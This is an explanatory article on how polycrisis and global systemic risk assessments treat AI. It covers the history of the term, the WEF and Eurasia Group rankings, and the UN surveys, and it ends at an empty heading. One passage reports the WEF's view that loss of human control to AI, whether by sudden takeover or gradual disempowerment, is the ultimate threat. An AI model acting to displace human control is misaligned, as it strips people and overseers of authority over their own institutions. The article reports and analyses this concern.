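# Artificial intelligence in polycrisis and global systemic risk assessments

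## What do "polycrisis" and "global systemic risk" mean?

A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems, such as the climate, the economy and international security, that worsen one another and so do more harm together than they would separately. A global systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a worldwide system spreads and disrupts the whole. International bodies, insurers, governments and research groups use both ideas to assess global dangers, and since 2023 they have devoted growing space in their assessments to artificial intelligence (AI).

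Assessments of polycrisis and global systemic risk differ on the role of AI. Some treat it as one more crisis, some as a cause that worsens the others, and some as a danger that would exist even without other crises. The disagreement is partly about evidence. It is also about words, because writers have used "polycrisis" in several senses, and "systemic risk" means different things to a bank regulator, a European lawmaker and an AI safety researcher.

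### From Morin and Kern to the Cascade Institute

The French theorist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in their 1999 book *Homeland Earth*. They had looked for the world's central problem, and considered "technoscience" for the part, but found every candidate tangled up with the others. "There is no single vital problem, but many vital problems", they concluded, in a passage quoted in Unpopular Front's *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*

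For two decades, mostly specialists used the word "polycrisis". The sustainability scholar Mark Swilling used it in the 2010s for interactions in the global political economy that multiply the overall impact of separate crises. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied it more narrowly to the European Union's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. In *The polycrisis*, the Finnish philosopher Ville Lähde traces Juncker's idea to a 2016 speech about security threats that coincided and reinforced each other.

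The historian Adam Tooze then made the word famous. In a *Financial Times* column of October 2022, he described unlike shocks that interact, making the whole more overwhelming than the sum of the parts. His definition was partly psychological, since he held that a problem becomes a crisis when it challenges people's ability to cope and so threatens their identity. Three months later the World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, took up the term in its *Global Risks Report*. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026), much of the confusion about the term arose because it spread first as a policy slogan and scholars had to define it afterwards.

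The most influential attempt to do so is *Global polycrisis*, by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) at the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Canada. It defines a global polycrisis as a "causal entanglement of crises" that spans several global systems and markedly worsens humanity's prospects. In its model, each crisis arises when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses. Two systems in crisis would technically be enough, but Lawrence and colleagues see little need for the concept until there are three or more, when the possible combinations multiply. They deliberately left the required amount of harm vague. An earlier working paper from the same institute, which Lähde quotes, was much stricter. It required a "cascading, runaway failure of Earth's natural and social systems" that was irreversible and catastrophic. The looser definition makes it far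 easier to hold, as Lawrence and colleagues do, that the world is already in a polycrisis.

Other scholars have mostly followed them. *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025) screened 2,299 publications and analysed the 59 that dealt seriously with the subject. Of the 22 that defined or described polycrisis, 16 referred to multiple crises, 14 to entanglement, and 11 to effects that cascade or exceed the sum of the parts. Among the crises included, climate change appeared in 51 of the 59 publications and human health in 41. Few mentioned a crisis of technology. Rakowski and colleagues ran their searches in mid-2024 and expected AI to come up more often in later work, either as a crisis or as a driver of other crises.

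### Linked crises and coinciding crises

An example from eastern Africa shows what the causal link adds. Swarms of desert locusts began to spread there in July 2019, months before Covid-19 appeared, and became the worst invasion in 70 years for Kenya and in 25 for Ethiopia and Somalia. The two disasters had separate origins. If they had merely coincided, the total damage would have been the crops the locusts ate plus the illness and lost income the virus caused.

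Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Polycrisis*, a review in *Global Sustainability*, that what happened was worse. The pandemic disrupted supplies of pesticide and equipment and diverted global attention, so efforts to control the swarms were inadequate. Meanwhile, lockdowns disrupted trade and threatened food production in places that were already losing their harvests. Each disaster did more harm because of the other. This suggests testing any claimed link between two crises by asking whether one would have done as much damage without the other.

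Mark and colleagues class this episode as a "compound disaster" rather than a polycrisis, because it stayed within one region and a limited period. They use "polycrisis" for such interactions when they spread across large parts of the world and several kinds of system, under lasting pressures that leave little time to recover before the next shock.

Mark and colleagues also disagree with the Cascade Institute about when a crisis begins. Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that actually harms many people. By that definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was only an acute risk of a crisis. Mark and colleagues count it as a crisis because they define the word as a period of high and usually rising risk that demands urgent decisions. The difference matters for AI because many of the gravest harms that people fear from it have not happened. Those dangers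 could be among the crises in a polycrisis under Mark and colleagues' definition, but under the Cascade definition they are still only risks.

### Objections to the term

The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the idea at Davos in 2023 as "just history happening". The implied criticism that the term is vague has some basis. Rakowski and colleagues excluded 106 publications after reading them in full, 45 of them because they used "polycrisis" only as a buzzword. Specialists also disagree about the term. In *More than a buzzword?*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) asked fifty experts to sort statements about it by how far they agreed with them. They found four distinct views, which differed on what drives a polycrisis and how far to trust current systems of knowledge. All the experts rejected the idea that the term is a mere buzzword, though people who work on a concept seldom think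 it empty.

Lähde replies to Ferguson that people use "polycrisis" to mean two things. "A" polycrisis is a general category, which might include the First World War together with the influenza pandemic and the hyperinflation that followed. Scepticism about this sense is fair, and only practice can show whether the category helps anyone understand such episodes better. "The" polycrisis is a name for the present era, and Lähde thinks Ferguson's jibe does not apply to it at all, because no earlier society lived with this much carbon dioxide in the air or with economies so dependent on one another.

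Thomas Homer-Dixon argues in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time* that the polycrisis is new because the world's systems have become more closely connected and more alike. Human energy use has grown sixfold since 1950, and air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020. The same software, financial instruments and crop varieties are now used nearly everywhere. A shock can therefore spread quickly and do similar damage wherever it lands, as a blight does in a field of genetically identical corn.

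This is a good argument that the world has become more fragile, but it does not show that crises now happen together more often. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025), the one attempt here to count them, covers national shocks from 1970 to 2019 and finds that their co-occurrence levelled off or declined in every region after 2000. This makes it harder to assume that the polycrisis is steadily worsening, but it does not refute Homer-Dixon, because the data stop just before the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and shocks that occur together need not be causally linked.

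A more damaging objection is that people see links between events that are only weakly related. In *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, the international relations scholar Daniel Drezner grants that a more connected world could suffer a more connected catastrophe. But he thinks that much of the talk of polycrisis comes down to climate change, and that its proponents assume powerful feedbacks that may not exist between systems. Lawrence and colleagues partly agree, writing that not every crisis is significantly connected to every other and that the concept should not be stretched to cover all of humanity's problems. Yet Rakowski and colleagues found that nearly all authors agree that crises are entangled but rarely investigate how. Most of the 59 publications described the interactions in narrative form, and only one was based on a model of the system's dynamics. The critics have the stronger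 case here, because the field has asserted many more links than it has measured.

Other critics accept that crises are linked but argue that the links can help as well as harm. The economist Noah Smith replied to Tooze that the world's economy and politics have many mechanisms that counteract shocks, and that a response to one crisis can relieve another, an idea called "polysolutions". Drezner observed that the shortages of container ships and computer chips in 2021 had become gluts by early 2023. The historian Harold James (2024) argues that such moments are not new and tend to produce innovations that leave people richer and safer. One crisis can also ease another directly, as when the pandemic sharply but temporarily reduced greenhouse gas emissions.

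Defenders answer that relief from one problem often creates another later. Asher Miller, replying to Drezner in Resilience's *Is “Polycrisis” the Right Word for Our Times?* (2023), drew on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who held that complex societies solve their problems by adding more complexity, which works for a while but leaves them less able to cope later. Mark and colleagues give two examples. Desalination turned Israel from an importer of water into an exporter, but a breakdown of the plants could now endanger the country's supply. Japan's sea walls hold back tsunamis but trap the water when rivers flood. These reviewers adopt "polysolutions" as a goal for policy, meaning measures designed to help with several crises at once, such as public libraries that also serve as shelters in a heatwave. Their claim is weaker than Smith's, because he expects much of the relief to come from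 mechanisms that already exist, while they expect it only where somebody has planned for it.

People also disagree about the politics of the term "polycrisis". Critics on the left, including the economist Baki Güney Işıkara, object that talk of many entangled crises hides a single cause, capitalism. Lähde accepts this explanation for climate change but not for every crisis, since lead pollution, for example, harmed societies long before capitalism existed. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space*, a scholarly reply to Lawrence and colleagues, argues that they should be more explicit about the politics that come with their framework.

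### Systemic risk and existential risk

Ordinary risk assessment estimates how likely a particular event is, such as a fire or a bankruptcy, and how much harm it would do. Systemic risk is the risk that an entire system will break down. When a bank fails, its shareholders and creditors lose money. If its creditors include other banks, and their losses frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, the failure can stop credit across a country, and the damage may then spread to employment and politics. A systemic risk is global when the system spans the world, as finance, food trade and the internet do.

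Lawrence and colleagues based their idea of polycrisis on systemic risk but distinguished the two. Systemic risk refers to harm that might occur, whereas in a polycrisis the chain of cause and effect has already begun. A polycrisis also arises from several systems, while analysts usually trace a systemic risk to one or two.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Lawrence and colleagues use the term only for extinction. They class the collapse of civilisation as a "catastrophic risk", along with events that kill 10 to 25% of humanity. They think a polycrisis could become that bad but need not. A polycrisis always involves several crises, while an existential catastrophe could come from a single event such as an asteroid impact.

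Two important AI policy documents define "systemic risk" differently. In the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is among the most capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks include the broad effects of widespread use, such as those on jobs and people's autonomy.

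The two senses can lead to nearly opposite classifications. Help from a powerful model in making a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, but the Safety Report classifies it as misuse. Job losses from thousands of modest AI tools are a systemic risk in the Safety Report, but would hardly count as one under the Act because they do not depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models. Polycrisis researchers adopted a third meaning, in which trouble spreads from one part of a system to another until the whole system fails, and neither of the other two senses requires this.

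### Kinds of report and kinds of role

Most published assessments of global danger take one of three forms. Global risk lists name worldwide dangers and usually rank them, based on a survey or the publisher's own judgement; the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* is the best known. Scenario studies describe several possible futures without predicting which will happen. Governments produce many of these as part of strategic foresight, which explores long-term futures to test policies against them. Opinion polls ask the public or a profession how likely or severe they think various risks are. These perception surveys record opinion rather than measure danger. The forms overlap because ranked lists are often based on such surveys. A risk's rank, its role in a scenario and the percentage of respondents worried about it cannot be converted to a common scale.

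A report that mentions AI gives it some causal role, often without saying which. An accelerant makes an existing crisis come sooner or more often, while an amplifier makes it do more damage or spread further. An independent threat could cause great harm even if no other crisis existed. The same thing can have more than one of these roles. Global heating is an accelerant of pandemics because it makes animal viruses more likely to jump to people. It is also an independent threat because it would be dangerous even without pandemics.

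## How did AI's rank in the main global risk lists change from 2023 to 2026?

AI had no entry of its own in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023*. It gained one the following year and has hardly moved since, ranking about 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th or 6th among risks over the next ten. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, moved AI down its own list from 3rd in 2023 to 8th in 2026. Neither list shows AI climbing steadily, although more respondents than before told the Forum's latest survey that they expect AI to cause a global crisis within the year.

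### How the Forum's survey works

The World Economic Forum ranks risks using its Global Risks Perception Survey, which it sends each year to people in its network of businesses, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society groups. For the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum collected 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302, after discarding blank, hurried and duplicate ones. People in business made up 38% of the respondents and academics 24%. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America.

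The number of survey respondents varies widely between editions. More than 1,200 people took part for the 2023 edition and 1,490 for the 2024 edition, but the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) drew on 909. Not every respondent answers every question. In the 2026 edition, 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk, compared with 780 the year before.

In the main question, respondents score the likely impact of each risk on people, the economy and the environment worldwide, from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), over the next two years and over the next ten. The Forum ranks the risks by average score. In a separate question, respondents pick the one risk they think most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and the Forum ranks the risks by number of votes. In both cases, a rank shows only how a risk compares with the others on the list.

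### From "frontier technologies" to a separate entry

The table gives the ranks from each edition, where 1st is the most severe. The Forum listed 32 risks in 2023, 34 in 2024, and 33 in 2025 and 2026.

| Edition | AI, 2 years | AI, 10 years | Misinformation, 2 years | Misinformation, 10 years | Cyber insecurity, 2 years | Cyber insecurity, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no entry | no entry | 16th | 11th | 8th | 8th |
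| 2024 | 29th | 6th | 1st | 5th | 4th | 8th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th | 1st | 5th | 5th | 9th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 8th |

The closest entry to AI in 2023 was "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which the Forum defined to include AI, brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. Respondents ranked this category last of the 32 risks over two years and 18th over ten. These rankings don't show how respondents would have ranked AI alone.

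Timing probably explains much of the lack of interest in AI. The World Economic Forum closed the survey on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention. The 2023 edition did discuss AI in its text, as one of several technologies that could spread false information, widen inequality and disrupt both manual and office jobs. But its polycrisis scenarios centred on shortages of food, water, metals and minerals.

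AI ranked 6th over ten years in 2024, the first year it had its own entry. The remaining frontier technologies ranked only 25th over ten years in 2026, which suggests that AI accounts for most of the long-term worry about new technology. Some of AI's jump may be due to the new label, because people worry more easily about a named technology that is constantly in the news than about a miscellaneous category. The Forum introduced the label just as public interest in AI surged, so its data cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the surge.

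The worry is also older than the table suggests. In the 2022 edition, adverse technological advances ranked 8th over a ten-year horizon, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The low rank in 2023 may therefore have been a temporary dip while most people were focused on the war in Ukraine and the cost of living.

Misinformation moved much further than AI did. In the ranking of risks over the next two years, it rose from 16th in 2023 to 1st in 2024, stayed there in 2025, and slipped to 2nd in 2026, behind geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rival countries). AI is part of the reason for its high rank. The World Economic Forum wrote in its 2025 edition that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, lets people make false or misleading content on a large scale, and that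 this content is becoming harder to tell from human work.

In 2024 the Forum combined AI and misinformation in one item. For its question about the coming year, respondents could choose up to five risks from a separate list of 20, and 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which ranked second. In 2025 the Forum dropped that list and asked respondents to choose one of the main 33 risks. Misinformation then ranked 4th and AI 13th. Anyone who looks only for "AI" in the rankings will therefore miss some of the concern about it, because respondents may count it under another heading.

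The 2025 cyber ranks are also not strictly comparable with those for other years. That year the World Economic Forum renamed "cyber insecurity" as "cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime into an entry for crime. In 2026 it restored the old name and put cybercrime back in the definition, and the crime entry fell 14 places in the ten-year ranking. The fall seems to result at least partly from the relabelling, although the Forum maintains that the basic concept behind each risk has stayed broadly the same.

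### AI in the 2026 ranking

In the 2026 results, AI ranked 8th for the current year, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. These rankings seem inconsistent, because many risks would have to overtake AI within two years and then fall behind it again.

The counting method explains the first two results. For the current-year list, each respondent had one vote, and AI came 8th with 4% of the vote, or about fifty people. The two-year ranking averaged all respondents' scores, and AI's average was 3.50 out of 7. A small group that is very worried about AI can therefore push it up the current-year list while barely affecting its two-year average. That group seems to have grown, since AI came 13th in 2025 with at most about 2% of the vote.

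AI ranked 30th in the short term and 5th over ten years, where its average severity score rose to 5.28. This 25-place rise was the largest of any of the 33 risks, and the World Economic Forum presented it as one of the main findings of the 2026 edition. It is less remarkable given that biodiversity loss rose 24 places and had the largest increase in severity score of any risk. AI had also risen 25 places in the previous year's edition, from 31st to 6th. Respondents have worried far more about AI in the long term than in the short term ever since it joined the list.

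The World Economic Forum says the two-year rank may be low because respondents see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or because they see them as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The reason matters for AI's place in a polycrisis, because in the first case respondents may be thinking of AI mainly as a separate danger that has yet to arrive, while in the second they think it is already worsening other crises.

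There is some evidence for both readings. Asked about technology in general, 32% of respondents expected the next two years to be calm or stable, but only 18% expected the same of the next decade, which fits the idea that they see the danger as distant. The high rank of misinformation fits the idea that they count some of AI's harms under other headings. The survey results aren't enough to decide between the two readings, because respondents never had to say under which heading they would put, for example, a fake video that starts a riot.

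Respondents may also underestimate the near-term danger, so a low rank in a perception survey does not necessarily mean the risk is low. The World Economic Forum hinted at this in its 2025 edition when it warned against complacency about AI, given how quickly the technology was changing and spreading.

### Where business leaders worry most

The Forum also runs an Executive Opinion Survey, in which business leaders choose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. More than 11,000 leaders in 116 economies responded between March and June 2025. They were much more worried about AI than the two-year global ranking suggests. They ranked AI first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia, and fourth in the United States. AI was among the top five risks in 20 countries.

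Nearly half of those 20 countries are in South-East Asia or the Gulf. None is in Latin America, where crime, unemployment and poor public services dominate the answers. AI is also missing from the top five in Britain, France, India and Japan. The survey did not cover mainland China. The Forum does not explain the pattern, and Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam have no obvious common factor that would account for their answers.

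These results may be consistent with AI's 30th place in the global survey. The executives answered about their own countries, and the Forum ranked the risks by how often they were chosen, as it does for the question about the current year. A risk can rank high by this method if a sizeable minority puts it in their top five, even if everyone else considers it minor. Still, the national results make it harder to argue that decision-makers see AI only as a problem for the 2030s.

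### The argument of "AI at large"

Every edition of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report since 2024 has discussed AI at some length, but the emphasis has changed. The 2024 edition focused on market concentration, inequality between those who own the technology and those who do not, and the use of AI in war. The 2025 edition treated AI mainly as something that deepens political polarization and speeds up biotechnology. The 2026 edition has a chapter called "AI at large", in which the Forum argues that AI has become "a systemic force shaping economies, societies and security".

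The chapter describes something close to a polycrisis, though the Forum does not use the word there. The Forum argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because failures could cascade from one area of life to another. Lost jobs would disrupt families and then politics, false information would deepen distrust of institutions, and authoritarian governments would use surveillance against the resulting unrest. Once established, these loops could sustain themselves. The Forum does not explain why earlier technologies lacked this potential, even though nineteenth-century factories also changed work, family life and politics.

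The chapter includes two very different estimates of the effect on jobs. The Forum estimates from its own survey of employers that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 while 170 million new ones appear. Those totals also include the effects of ageing populations and the shift to clean energy, so they are a poor guide to the effect of AI alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%.

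In the Forum's worst case, rivalry between countries discourages governments from regulating AI, and companies use it to replace workers rather than to help them. New kinds of work appear too slowly to replace the lost jobs. Most of the gains go to owners of capital and highly skilled workers, so inequality rises. The political effects grow when managers and professionals start losing their jobs, because these people have influence and expect security. Cities that depend on office work could turn into a "white-collar rust belt", and some unemployed graduates might be drawn to extremism. Consumers would spend less, while governments with heavy debts and shrinking tax revenues could do little to help. The Forum calls the result a permanently K-shaped economy, in which some people's fortunes keep rising while others' keep falling.

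American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026), far below the range that Amodei thought possible by 2030. But Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to people never being hired, possibly because of AI.

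The Forum's argument also depends on job loss leading to inequality and inequality leading to polarization. The evidence for these links comes partly from the Forum's own survey, which showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked which other risks each would trigger. Inequality had the most connections for the second year running, and the Forum concludes that it spreads problems from the labour market to politics. The opinions of 934 people about what causes what are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true. Rakowski and colleagues found the same weakness in academic work on polycrisis.

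The Forum argues that many people would miss the purpose and identity that work gives them, even if governments used the profits of AI to pay everyone a basic income. It points to research that links unemployment to depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. It also warns that fake videos and AI-written falsehoods could become so common within a decade that citizens no longer agree on basic facts. Politicians could then dismiss a real scandal as fake, and voters would have no reliable way to check.

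AI is dangerous in war largely because of its speed. If both sides let automated systems respond, a military crisis that once took hours or days to develop could escalate in seconds. The Forum gives the example of an early-warning system that misinterprets a missile test and provokes a reaction from the other side's AI. A technical error could then start a war that neither government chose. Leaders would have no time to think or talk to one another, which deterrence has traditionally relied on.

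Human supervision would be a limited safeguard because officers under pressure may trust an AI system too much, or notice only the results that confirm what they already believe. An enemy could also show them forged orders or fake battlefield footage, or corrupt the system's training data. Each major power is rushing to adopt military AI for fear that its rivals will do so first, which leaves less time for testing. The Forum also worries that small groups could use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure. It cites both sides' use of AI in Ukraine for intelligence, autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but gives no example of AI accidentally escalating a conflict.

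The Forum describes a loss of control to AI systems as the "ultimate threat to societies". It includes in this both a sudden takeover by a superhuman machine and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. The gradual loss could happen even if AI improves only in small steps, as AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over more of people's work. The Forum adds that it could happen faster if companies use AI to develop better AI, since they might no longer understand their own systems.

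This argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Its subtitle is "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", but the Forum leaves the word "existential" out of its discussion of AI. The Forum also does not address whether people could ever regain the influence they had lost, although the answer would determine whether the loss was an existential catastrophe or a very serious but temporary one. Readers who skip the endnote could easily miss that one of the main arguments in a global risk list for business and political leaders comes from research on existential risk.

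The Forum's proposed remedies deal mostly with the labour market. It wants governments and companies to pay for retraining, watch for early signs of trouble and extend social protection to people who lose their jobs. It also calls for common minimum standards of safety and transparency, particularly for military AI and for systems that make decisions on a large scale. It compares the cooperation needed for these standards to that on nuclear and biological weapons. It regards a gradual loss of control as the ultimate threat but proposes no specific measures against it.

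None of these scenarios explains why respondents ranked AI 5th over ten years. The Forum defines the AI entry as any negative consequence, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so one person may have given it a 7 because of unemployment and another because of nuclear war. The chapter presents the Forum's own view of what could go wrong, developed through interviews and workshops, and the survey results neither support nor contradict it.

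### Eurasia Group's list

Each January, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks* lists the ten political risks that the firm's analysts consider most important for the year ahead. The list reflects one firm's judgement rather than a survey. AI has appeared in all four editions since 2023, each time under a new title.

| Year | AI's rank | Title of the entry | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3rd | "Weapons of mass disruption" | Autocrats and demagogues use AI to mislead and control people |
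| 2024 | 4th | "Ungoverned AI" | AI develops faster than governments can regulate it |
| 2025 | 8th | "AI unbound" | Governments regulate less while AI grows more capable |
| 2026 | 8th | "AI eats its users" | AI companies in need of revenue exploit the people who use their products |

In January 2023 Eurasia Group ranked AI 3rd, while the Forum did not list it separately. Eurasia Group published its list a few weeks after ChatGPT was released, but the Forum's respondents had answered before the release. A small team of analysts can react to news within weeks, whereas a survey of a thousand people is several months old when it is published.

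The titles show a change in whom Eurasia Group blamed for AI's harms. In 2023 it blamed political leaders who used AI as a weapon against their opponents and their own citizens. In 2024 and 2025 it blamed governments for failing to restrain the technology. By 2026 it was most concerned about AI companies, which it expected to repeat the mistakes of social media by putting revenue ahead of their users' interests. This danger is much more ordinary than accidental war or the loss of human control, and it could plausibly do harm within a year.

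AI could fall from 3rd to 8th on Eurasia Group's list without the firm becoming less worried about it, because the list has only ten places and other risks can become more urgent. In 2025 and 2026, the firm gave several of the higher places to the consequences of Donald Trump's return to the American presidency. The United Nations and the insurers AXA and Allianz also rank AI, but they survey different groups of people and use different lists. Even the same rank can mean different things, since the World Economic Forum and Eurasia Group both placed AI 8th for 2026, which is near the top of the Forum's list of 33 risks but near the bottom of Eurasia Group's list of ten.

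## What does the United Nations system say about AI as a global risk?

The United Nations (UN) has twice surveyed officials and experts about global risks. In 2024, respondents ranked AI only 17th of 28 risks in importance, although many expected it to do serious harm by 2031. In 2026, respondents were much more worried about AI and thought international institutions were poorly prepared for it. A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI. But the panel has little evidence on how harm spreads from individuals to whole societies, and its mandate excludes military AI.

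### The first survey

The first survey ran from February to May 2024, and its results appeared the following year in the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024). Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and again for how severe the harm would be. The UN multiplied the two scores to get the risk's importance, which could be at most 49.

The United Nations (2024) received 1,786 survey responses and kept 1,111 of them, from 136 countries. It discarded most of the others because they left too many questions unanswered. Risk specialists and academics made up 39% of the respondents and civil society groups 35%. Fewer than 10% came from business, compared with 38% in the World Economic Forum's latest survey.

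Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2 points. AI scored 31.0, equivalent to respondents rating both its likelihood and its severity at about 5.6 out of 7. The scores were close together, and two more points would have put AI in the top ten.

The UN's definition of its entry on "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. Several of these also have their own entries. Misinformation ranked 3rd, rising inequality 5th and large-scale war 10th. "Technology-driven power concentration", which includes the growing power of private companies, ranked 19th. As in the Forum's survey, respondents may have counted some of AI's harms under other entries.

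In a separate question, respondents chose when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity. For AI, 42% chose 2025 to 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. A new pandemic came next with 41%, followed by a breakdown in cybersecurity with 38%.

AI led the period up to 2031 partly because fewer people thought its harms had already begun. Respondents could choose only one period for each risk, and 84% said that misinformation was already doing such harm, which left at most 16% to choose a later date. AI's lead therefore does not mean that respondents thought it was the risk most likely to do harm by 2031. The result is also compatible with AI's 17th place for importance, because the importance score ignores timing and counts a disaster expected in 2045 as much as one expected next year.

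AI was among the ten most important risks in two regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. The Forum found a similar pattern among business leaders, who worried about AI most often in South-East Asia and the Gulf. The agreement between two such different groups is notable, but the UN's regional results come from only 90 and 71 respondents.

### Preparedness and "global vulnerability"

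For each of five randomly selected risks, respondents also rated from 1 to 7 how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN and its agencies, could identify the risk early, make it less likely, and limit the damage. The UN averaged the three scores to measure preparedness. AI scored 4.1, eighth from the bottom, but scores ranged only from 3.6 for events in space, such as solar flares, to 4.8 for climate inaction.

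AI's low score came almost entirely from the first ability, identifying dangers early. Institutions scored 4.2 on this for AI, compared with an average of 4.7 across all risks. They scored only 0.1 below average for making the harm less likely, and average for limiting the damage. Respondents seem to have doubted mainly that institutions would notice AI's dangers in time.

The UN calls a risk a "global vulnerability" if it is both important and poorly prepared for. It plotted the 28 risks by importance and lack of preparedness, and eleven fall in the corner where both are high. Misinformation stands out, and the others form an environmental group, a societal group, and a technological group of AI, power concentration and cybersecurity.

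AI only just qualifies as one of the eleven "global vulnerabilities", with an importance score slightly below the average of 31.5. The UN gives no cut-off, and its choice of the eleven seems inconsistent. The spread of non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, had the same importance score as power concentration and a lower preparedness score, yet only power concentration made the list. The label therefore seems to depend partly on the UN's own judgement, and it doesn't mean that the UN found AI to be among the world's eleven worst dangers.

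### AI's place among the connections

The United Nations also asked respondents how the risks affect one another. For each of their five risks, respondents named the other risk most likely to cause it, the one that would most worsen its impact, and the one most likely to result from it. The first two questions roughly match the distinction between an accelerant and an amplifier. The answers could have shown which of these roles respondents think AI plays, but the UN's map of the connections does not separate the two.

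Geopolitical tensions had the most connections, and their link to large-scale war was the strongest. AI was not among the ten risks with the strongest connections and appears in that list only once, as a knock-on effect of another risk. This suggests that few respondents in early 2024 thought of AI as a main driver of other crises. The Forum describes it that way in its 2026 edition.

However, the question may have hidden a smaller role for AI. Respondents could name only one cause for each risk, so a factor that contributes a little to many crises would get hardly any votes. Someone who believes AI makes misinformation worse, for example, might still name geopolitical tensions as its main cause.

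The UN used the survey to write four scenarios for the years up to 2050, which range from a collapse of international cooperation to a great improvement in it. The crises start with collapsing ice shelves, a fake video, a pandemic and a worldwide cybersecurity failure, and no scenario begins with an AI disaster. When the ice shelves collapse, countries with AI and satellite data protect their own people and use their advantage to gain political and military strength.

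The scenario about the fake video comes closest to a polycrisis, illustrating how a response to one crisis could worsen others. The video, which shows a country preparing for war against an ally, spreads quickly in many languages. Governments respond by cutting their networks off from one another and racing to build data centres and develop new technology, which increases fossil fuel use and rare earth mining. Their distrust of one another also makes pandemics and wars harder to prevent. The UN does not predict that this will happen, and the scenario includes no evidence of how likely each step is.

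### The second survey

The UN published its second survey on 15 September 2026, with answers from 1,300 people in 155 countries. The UN said concerns about AI and frontier technologies, including the risk of power concentration, "rose sharply". Respondents still rated climate inaction the most important risk, but war and other political dangers had become central concerns. Biorisks and new pandemics fell the most in importance.

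The most widely reported result was that large-scale war had risen 16 places. 吳 (2026), in *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險 36%憂「一年內波及」*, an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, does not specify in which ranking. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that the ranking was by imminence, or how soon respondents expect the harm. Xinhua must be right, because war was already 10th in importance in 2024 and could have risen at most nine places in that ranking. In the new survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within one year and 76% within seven.

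The same caution applies to the other changes that Xinhua lists, such as a seven-place rise for cybersecurity and a 17-place fall for biodiversity loss. The rise for cybersecurity shows that respondents expect cyber failures sooner, relative to other risks, but not necessarily that they consider them more important. Xinhua does not list AI among the large rises, and the UN's summary of its findings does not quantify the sharp rise in concern about AI.

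The preparedness rankings are more specific. The table compares the four technological risks, with 1st meaning most important or best prepared.

| Risk | Importance, 2024 | Preparedness, 2024 | Preparedness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 17th | 21st | 24th |
| Power concentration | 19th | 23rd | 22nd |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14th | 27th | 26th |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26th | 22nd | 27th |

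AI's fall of three places could reflect a very small change in opinion, since only 0.1 points separated 21st place from 24th in 2024. It is more telling that respondents in both surveys put all four technological risks in the bottom third.

吳 reports that respondents to the second survey identified 705 links between risks. If each direction counts once, 28 risks allow only 756 links, so respondents connected nearly every risk with every other. The total is therefore limited support for the idea of a polycrisis, and it doesn't help much in identifying which links matter. The strongest link was again between geopolitical tensions and war. Respondents thought that misinformation, resource shortages, economic fragmentation and weak international institutions all raised those tensions. AI may contribute through misinformation, but this kind of survey can't show how much.

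### The scientific panel

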